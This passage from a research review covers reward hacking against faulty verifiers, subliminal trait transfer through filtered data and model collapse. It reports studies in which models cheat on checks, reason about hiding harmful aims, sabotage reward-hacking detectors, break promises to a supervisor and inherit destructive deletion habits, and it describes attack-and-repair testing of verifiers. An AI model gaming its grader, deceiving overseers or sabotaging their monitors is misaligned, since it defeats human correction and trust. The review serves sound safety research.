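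Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and wrong programs didn't become more common during training. GRPO helps explain this. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, all of them get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, however, every program that passed was wrong.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found clear harm from a different kind of fault. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. The policies were small enough for a program to determine exactly which facts mattered to each decision, so the researchers could give every explanation a true score. They then trained the model with verifiers they had deliberately weakened.

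Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model started with a true score of 0.731:

| What the verifier checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reasons | 0 | 0.871 |
| The listed facts are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| No important fact is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
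| The decision is correct | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows don't penalize irrelevant facts, so they are optimistic, meaning they score explanations too highly. The model learned to list nearly every fact. With the second-row verifier, its apparent score reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667.

The verifier in the last row can't tell good reasons from bad ones at all, yet it did less damage. The model almost always made the correct decision, so all its attempts got the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Some faults were harmless. For example, a language-model judge worked about as well as the exact verifier, presumably because it mostly ranked explanations correctly. The verifier that ignored padding did some harm in all ten further runs, but the amount varied too much to predict.

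The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on whether one trick works across many tasks. A gap in one MBPP test rewards a particular wrong program that earns nothing on other exercises, whereas padding an explanation earned more reward on every task. A language model that writes thousands of checks from the same prompt could easily leave the same gap in many of them, which would make it more likely that one trick works across many tasks.

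*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap of this kind. The tasks asked for a general rule, for example that trains with a red car go east. The researchers' program checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing them one by one. The researchers trained two identical models, one with this check and one with a stricter check that also renamed the trains. The first model relied on lists more and more, while the second hardly used them.

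### Does the habit spread?

An agent can hack its reward without any idea of what a reward is. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It had learned only which movements scored. A language model, however, can reason about how someone will grade its work. Reward-seeking means acting on such reasoning, and it can lead to good or bad behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

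The main evidence that cheating can spread to other behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat in coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their checks were open to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned on every test the researchers tried. It reasoned about hiding harmful aims in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. When given part of the researchers' own project to work on, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking 12% of the time.

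Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting" all helped. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so it presumably doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. This reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

Later attempts with other models have given weaker results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute with the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models consistently learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was much less consistent. The post's own experiment used reinforcement learning alone and produced cheating without severe misalignment. One possible explanation is that the documents in Anthropic's experiment, which describe cheating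 as cheating, contribute to the broader misalignment. If so, honest mistakes that pass a weak test would be less dangerous.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants a high score and one that wants to do the task well usually behave the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

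The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Coding tasks with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, showed a similar trend on average. Training gpt-oss-120b specifically to cheat also raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points on one of these style preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a second model trained to cheat changed much less.

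It isn't clear how general this is. The o3 results come from a single run, and the released model also had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

Varied training environments could make reward-seeking more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Under their equation for how behaviours spread, if 10,000 updates cover ten environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them benefits from 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, the trick benefits from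 only ten updates, while a strategy that works everywhere benefits from all 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis with a toy model, similarly concluded that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so variety alone doesn't explain why training would favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking needs some other advantage, and faulty checks provide one because they reward a model for working out what the grader accepts. Generated environments could therefore increase the risk of reward-seeking by adding both variety and faulty checks.

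### Finding and closing the gaps

The easiest defence is to test a verifier for faults before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this with fuzzing, a standard software security method that feeds a program large numbers of awkward inputs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers and generated wrong answers to test them. The verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls and 56% in programming. Stricter versions accepted none. Because Ray created both the faults and the inputs, these rates don't measure how often typical verifiers fail, but they show which fixes matter. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Among existing open-source tools, one verifier accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while a stricter one accepted none but could read fewer answer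 formats.

Zhang's preliminary audit sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which exercises would later reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

A second defence is to keep a new test only if it accepts a known correct solution and rejects a known wrong one. With this rule, Rajan's system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. This rule requires a correct solution, however, and the solution is a weaker standard if it comes from the same model that wrote the check, as in DeepSeek's pipeline.

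Zeng and colleagues went further by repeating attack and repair. They first moved the verifier to a separate sandbox, so that the agent couldn't tamper with it. One model then searched for exploits with full access to the verifier's code, and another wrote a repair. The system kept a repair only if a reviewer approved it, known honest solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Then the search began again. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the resulting checks combine human and model work. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then succeeded, in per cent:

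| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| One repair, based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

The sandbox alone prevented more than half of the successful attacks without the code, and repeated repair prevented more than half of the rest. Omitting the safeguards for honest solutions from the single repair reduced successful attacks without the code further, to 18.6%, but also reduced honest success to 83.0%.

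These attacks came from models instructed to cheat, not from an agent trained against the repaired checks. An agent in training usually can't read the verifier's code either, but it gets feedback on every attempt and can learn much of what it would have learned from reading the code. The 63.1% success rate for attackers who could read the code may therefore be a better indication of the risk during training.

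## What can filtering remove from model-produced data, and what gets through?

The checks that score an agent's attempts can also select its training data. A filter can drop impossible or malformed tasks, keep tasks of a useful difficulty, or keep only the rollouts that a judge marks as successful. The harm from a filter's mistakes depends on how the data is used. Under GRPO, a broken task mostly wastes computation, since an agent that always fails gets no gradient from it. But if the filter lets a failed rollout into a dataset for imitation, the model is trained to copy it.

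### Dropping broken tasks

The simplest way to filter tasks is to check whether a capable model can do them. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, strong models attempt each generated task, and the pipeline removes tasks in which they leave too many of the planned steps undone. It also rewrites mathematics problems as everyday scenarios and keeps a problem only if Qwen3-235B gives the same answer three times.

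This second rule also removes hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try and its wrong answers seldom coincide, the rule keeps the problem with probability p³, which is 73% for p = 0.9 but only 12.5% for p = 0.5. The rule also keeps a problem if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

DeepSeek's rule, which keeps a task if the model succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, removes far fewer hard tasks. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of being kept. But the rule depends heavily on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an impossible task has a 63% chance of being kept.

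Other tasks are too easy because they reveal the solution. The pipeline in *Meta-Task* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, first keeps only rollouts that pass all of a task's tests. A language model then removes any where comments in the code gave away the solution or the interaction was too short to teach much.

### Choosing tasks of useful difficulty

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is p. The squared distance from this average is (1 − p)² for a success and p² for a failure, so the variance of the reward is

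p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of the attempts succeed. It falls to 0.09 when 10% or 90% of them succeed, and to 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* uses a standard inequality to explain why low variance weakens learning. For the actions a that the policy π might take in some situation,

‖average of ∇log π(a) × A(a)‖ ≤ √(average of ‖∇log π(a)‖²) × √(variance of A(a))

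Here ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely, and A(a) is the action's advantage. If all the likely actions lead to about the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the update.

GRPO changes this picture a little, because it divides by the standard deviation. In every group that contains both successes and failures, the squared advantages average exactly 1, whether one attempt in eight succeeded or four. Difficulty then matters mainly through the chance of getting a mixed group at all. For eight attempts, this chance is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

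| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts needed for 100 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 10,400 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 1,400 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 90% | 890 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 810 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 1,400 |

Replacing tasks that have a 1% success rate with tasks that have a 50% rate would cut the number of rollouts by a factor of about 13, but replacing tasks that have a 25% rate would save very few. A filter therefore doesn't have to be precise, as long as it avoids tasks with success rates near 0% or 100%.

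The size of this saving depends on when the filter acts. DAPO has to generate uniform groups of rollouts before discarding them, while MAGELLAN avoids much of that computation by predicting success before the agent practises.

Estimates of difficulty are also rough. With eight attempts at a task whose true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the true rate changes as the agent learns. A faulty judge is a worse problem. If the judge accepts 10% of failures, an impossible task appears to have a 10% success rate. According to the table, 57% of the task's groups will then be mixed, and the agent will learn only the judge's errors from them. This problem also affects DreamGym's selection by reward variance.

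### Keeping only the successful rollouts

Rejection sampling means generating many attempts, discarding those that fail a check and training on the rest, usually by imitation. Suppose 10% of an agent's rollouts succeed, and a judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 100 succeed and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 90 of the 900 failures. Half of the rollouts it keeps are therefore failures, although it judges 90% of all rollouts correctly.

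In general, if p is the agent's success rate, r the share of successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, the proportion of kept rollouts that really succeeded is

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

With the same judge, 10% of the kept rollouts would be wrong if half of the attempts succeeded, but 92% would be wrong if only 1% succeeded. The filter is least reliable on hard tasks, where new successful examples would be most valuable. If 10% of attempts succeeded, the judge could accept only about 0.5% of failures for 5% of the kept rollouts to be wrong.

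### How accurate the judges are

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 rollouts of web agents. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful rollouts. The fixed rules that came with the tests had a higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the successes, often because the agent had found a valid solution that the rules didn't cover. These judges are old by now, and two experts agreed on only 89.3% of a sample.

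Newer judges can accept far fewer failed rollouts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, in which a language model writes success criteria from the task alone. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so that it doesn't miss a mistake visible in only one screenshot. The verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed rollouts, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, two earlier judges. It also ran on a newer model than the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

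Even the difference between a 1% and an 8% false positive rate matters. If 10% of rollouts succeed and the verifier accepts 90% of those, 9% of the kept rollouts are wrong at the 1% rate and 44% at the 8% rate. At WebVoyager's rate, 82% would be wrong.

Checking the accepted rollouts directly avoids such assumptions. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people reviewed 480 rollouts that a judge had accepted as training data for computer-use agents. They rated 475 as full successes and the other five as partial ones. Among 480 rejected rollouts, they found only 25 full successes, so the strict threshold discarded little good data. In a similar audit in *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with the verifier on only 87 of 100 accepted rollouts, though most of the disagreements were borderline cases.

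Requiring several judges to agree can make a filter stricter. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods on 931 human-labelled rollouts of phone-operating agents, 53% of them successful. A filter that accepted rollouts approved by at least three methods had a precision of 90.0%, meaning that 90.0% of the rollouts it accepted were successes, and it kept 93.3% of all successes. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but kept only 67.4% of the successes. If these error rates also held for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, precision would be about 47% with three approvals and 66% with five. Losing a third of the successes is often acceptable for rejection sampling, because the agent can generate more rollouts.

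Wang and colleagues also used one of the methods as a source of GRPO rewards, with three different models as the judge. Here are the results in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter agent on the easier tasks of AndroidWorld, a phone simulator with built-in checks:

| Source of reward | Precision | Share of successes accepted | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 98.6 | 87.2 | 54.6 |
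| GPT-5-mini | 86.9 | 93.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2 | 93.6 | 39.9 |

The built-in rules also scored the final test, so the first agent had the advantage of training on the same checks. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, at 88.8%. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures, and its agent did slightly better, as we would expect if accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes. But this is weak evidence, because the two agents performed equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

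### Does filtering produce better agents?

Rejection sampling improves the average quality of the data but leaves less of it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a teacher's rollouts on generated terminal tasks. The model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on all the rollouts, 6.7% when trained only on completed ones, and 5.1% when trained only on successful ones. The filters discarded more than half of the data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

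Losing data did less damage in *Terminal-Universe* (2026). On one set of tasks, keeping only the 25,400 of 35,100 rollouts that passed the verifier changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, keeping 3,500 of 7,100 raised it from 53.2 to 55.4. The scores vary by 2 to 3 points, so neither gain is certain, but on the harder set, training on half the data worked at least as well as training on all of it. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to run machine learning experiments, got its best results by keeping only rollouts that outperformed a baseline program.

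Failed rollouts can be useful because most of their steps may be sound and because they may show how to deal with problems. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that filtering for success can remove failed installations, version conflicts and the repairs that follow, which could help an agent learn to recover from errors. Hou and colleagues' imitator, described earlier, also generalised well from a collection in which most answers were wrong.

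But a successful rollout can be a bad example. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the cause of a fault in a data system. In 27% to 33% of the rollouts with a correct diagnosis and a working fix, the agent had not gathered the evidence to support its answer. It may have guessed from the text of an error message. Even a filter that judged success perfectly would keep all of these rollouts.

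Filtering rollouts by how the agent worked can produce better training data than checking only for correct results. *ClawTrack* (2026) collected about 20,000 rollouts and trained models on two selections of 5,000. One was a random sample of rollouts with correct results, and the other contained the rollouts with the highest scores for their process. The second selection raised the share of tasks that models solved at least once in three tries by 10 to 19 points more than the first. Both selections were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

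*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) found a smaller advantage. Filtering rollouts by the agent's behaviour led to an overall score of 30.7, compared with 26.1 for filtering by results. The agent trained on behaviour-filtered data completed a training run in all 12 test settings, while the other agent did so in ten. However, filtering by results improved performance in eight settings, compared with seven for filtering by behaviour.

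### Relabelling instead of discarding

A system can keep a failed rollout by relabelling it with a goal that the agent did achieve, as LMA3 does while its agent practises. Relabelling is attractive for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't make new attempts. *Terminal Agents* describes AgentHER, which checks and relabels recorded rollouts.

The evidence for offline use is still limited, because LMA3's agent could keep making new attempts. Relabelling also favours goals the agent already reaches by accident, so it can't replace examples of goals the agent never reaches.

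### Traits that survive a content filter

All the filters so far depend on what a task or rollout visibly contains. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that contains no visible reference to it. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a copy of a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a prompt or extra training. This copy is the teacher.
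2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, computer code or solutions to mathematics problems.
3. A filter removes everything that refers to the trait. For numbers, it keeps only output in a strict format.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate what remains.

Student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time when asked, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students of a control teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce the preference.

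The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher that had been trained to write insecure code. Its students gave harmful answers after training on its number sequences, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students also became misaligned after training on the teacher's mathematical reasoning, which had been filtered to keep only correct solutions with harmless reasoning.

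To check whether the filter had missed traces of the traits, Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to classify the data. Neither method reliably detected the traits. A further experiment gave stronger evidence that the data's ordinary meaning did not carry them. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier version.

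### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Learning the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. The student still has the original parameters.
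2. Take any prompt, and let J be a table of how strongly each parameter affects the model's output for it. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd.
3. The student takes one small step to reduce this difference. With squared error and a step size of α, its parameters change by αJᵀJd.
4. Multiplying this change by d shows whether it points in the teacher's direction. The result is α‖Jd‖², which can't be negative because it is a squared length.

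The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, and it points towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the output. This holds whether the prompt is about numbers, owls or anything else. If the student had started with different parameters, it would have a different J, and its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so the product in step 4 would no longer be a square and could be negative.

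The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect is after thousands of them. But the effect also appeared in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where a student learned to classify digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

### How robust is the effect?

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, but the effect varied across traits, tasks and models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for some of this variation. Researchers can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Traits they couldn't produce this way, such as a preference for raccoons, didn't pass to student models either.

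*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It also shows that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differs between training and testing. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it predicts the direction of a training step and not the size of the final effect.

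A teacher can pass on useful skills as well as favourite animals, at least when the student already has some of the skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

### Transfer between different models

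The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says the effect needs the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one. Later experiments found transfer under looser conditions. In *subliminal learning across models*, a Gemma model answered ordinary open-ended questions while favouring a particular place, leader or religion. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the favourite, then had a language model remove any that still seemed to favour it. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers nevertheless developed the preference.

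The researchers concede that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the remaining text can contain faint associations with the favourite. The errors support this, since models trained on text that favoured Stalin often ended up preferring Lenin, which suggests that they had learned a related theme. A number sequence has no such theme, so its hidden signal depends on the model that wrote it. Using a teacher from another model family therefore protects against transfer through these model-specific signals, but not through related themes in the text.

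### From text to agents and rewards

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's habits can pass through filtered rollouts. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it plan harmless tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained students on the rest. The students then handled ambiguous situations, such as a suspicious file, in a simulated environment that carried out their actions:

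| Agent | Rollouts that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher that used reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

The second row is the important control because that teacher had learned from the same tasks in the same format. A language-model auditor removed only one more plan out of 1,200, and the habit still passed to the students. In a simpler test with only one action, students made destructive choices between 8.8% and 59.8% of the time across three training runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When the instructions forbade deletion, the students nearly always complied.

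The filter's selection of plans may have carried some of the signal. In the three runs, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 plans, and it removed every plan for some prompts. The remaining plans could each be harmless but form an unusual selection together. Larger models showed the effect even when the filter kept most of the data, so selection can't fully explain it.

Dang and colleagues' students learned by imitation, as did those in the original experiments. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, moved closer to learning from rewards. A neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal picked the best and worst list from each set of five. Training on these choices shifted the student towards that animal, and training on the reversed choices shifted it away, though the effect was weak for pandas. The judge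 made its choices before training began, so this was not yet reinforcement learning with fresh attempts.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested GRPO itself. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge based on the same model scored each text by how likely the judge would be to write it. One student's judge had a preference for elephants, for example, and the judge of an otherwise identical student had a preference for tigers. For a small update, a student's preference changes by roughly

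change in preference ≈ η × Σ A_i k_i

where η is the learning rate and A_i is the advantage of text i. The factor k_i measures how much making that text more likely also strengthens the preference for elephants. A hidden liking in the judge therefore reaches the student if it raises the scores of texts with a positive k_i, even when none of them has anything to do with elephants.

Kim and Choi found clear transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. In two of these combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals students named in their answers rarely changed. Judges that preferred harsh or rude answers also shifted some students' implied choices by up to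 one percentage point.

Transfer was undetectable when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. Also, most judges in agent training give a grade or verdict, which carries less information than the exact probability of a text. However, transfer persisted when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with rankings, so coarser rewards may not block it completely.

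None of these experiments tested whether a trait can pass through the tasks or environments that a model writes. Such a test would be most relevant to systems like Tool-R0, in which the task generator and the solver start as copies of the same model.

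## Does repeated training on model-produced data make models worse?

In self-training, a model produces data, a new version learns from it, and that version produces the next batch, often for many rounds. Errors too small to notice in one round can build up and cause model collapse, in which models lose accuracy and variety over the generations. Most of the theory covers models that learn to reproduce their data, and only part of it applies to agents that learn from rewards.

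### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

In the simplest case, which needs no neural network, we draw n numbers from a bell curve and fit a new curve to them by computing their mean and variance. We then discard those numbers, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, closer to the numbers than the true mean usually is, so the variance comes out slightly too small. Its expected value shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round, and after k rounds it is

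expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With n = 1,000, about 90% is left.

The fitted mean also drifts. Its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the expected variance lost so far. After 100 rounds with n = 100, this is 63% of the original variance, which puts the fitted mean roughly 0.8 original standard deviations from the true one.

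Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the variance from shrinking on average, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that it still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one round of each would leave 75% of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs but grows so much in a few that the average stays the same. For n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13% without it.

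Rare kinds of text disappear sooner than common ones. If 1% of texts are of a rare kind, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model that copies that sample's proportions will never produce that kind again.

### The language-model experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs have little variety and barely resemble the original data.

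Their main experiment trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote a continuation for every block, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation. The researchers tested each generation on real articles by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any original text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

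Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so some of the narrowing may come from this generation method rather than from training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that settings that favor probable text remove rare cases from the next training set.

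The decline also seems to have stopped. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, every round discards the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or joined it, and a fresh model then trained on the result. When data were replaced, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When data accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so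 the experiment tests drift from a starting collection and not from human writing.)

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacing the old stories with a larger set of new ones each time. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that each round adds random error to the labels on which the next model trains. Under replacement, every round contributes the same amount of squared error. Under accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its error counts for 1/i, or 1/i² after squaring. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. With a growing set that contains only new data, round i contributes about 1/i, and this sum grows slowly without limit. In multiples of the first model's squared error, the totals are:

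| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The bell curve behaves similarly. If each round adds 100 new numbers to the pool and removes none, the expected variance remains about 98% of the original, however many rounds follow.

A model can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. In the same study, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces kept broad features such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses. Their error also rose, though much more slowly than when new pictures replaced the old ones.

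Accumulation is much closer to how developers train large language models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers can also store the human text they already have.

### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error stopped growing.

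Pessimistic results continue to appear. Xie and Hu call collapse inevitable without real data, and say that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof covers a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed source that differs from the truth. More data adds more of the same error, which averaging can't remove. This is a good reason to worry about a biased generator, but the proof doesn't address errors building up over generations.

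Accumulating data doesn't always prevent models from getting worse either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation keeps models close to the truth under standard statistical conditions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed cases that break those conditions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the training set still contains all the real data. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

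A newer result deals with training sets in which nobody can tell real data from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed a bell curve fitted to everything collected so far, where each new batch is a mixture of both kinds. The fit converges to the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far)

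Any constant share of real data is enough, even 1%. With equal batches, the second factor is roughly 1/t, so the share of real data may shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/log t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t isn't.

Convergence can be extremely slow, however. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, it slows down. A short calculation for a generated share α above one half gives a squared error proportional to

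(amount of data)^(−2(1 − α))

Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, but 32 times as much when 90% is generated. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see value in detecting and removing generated samples.

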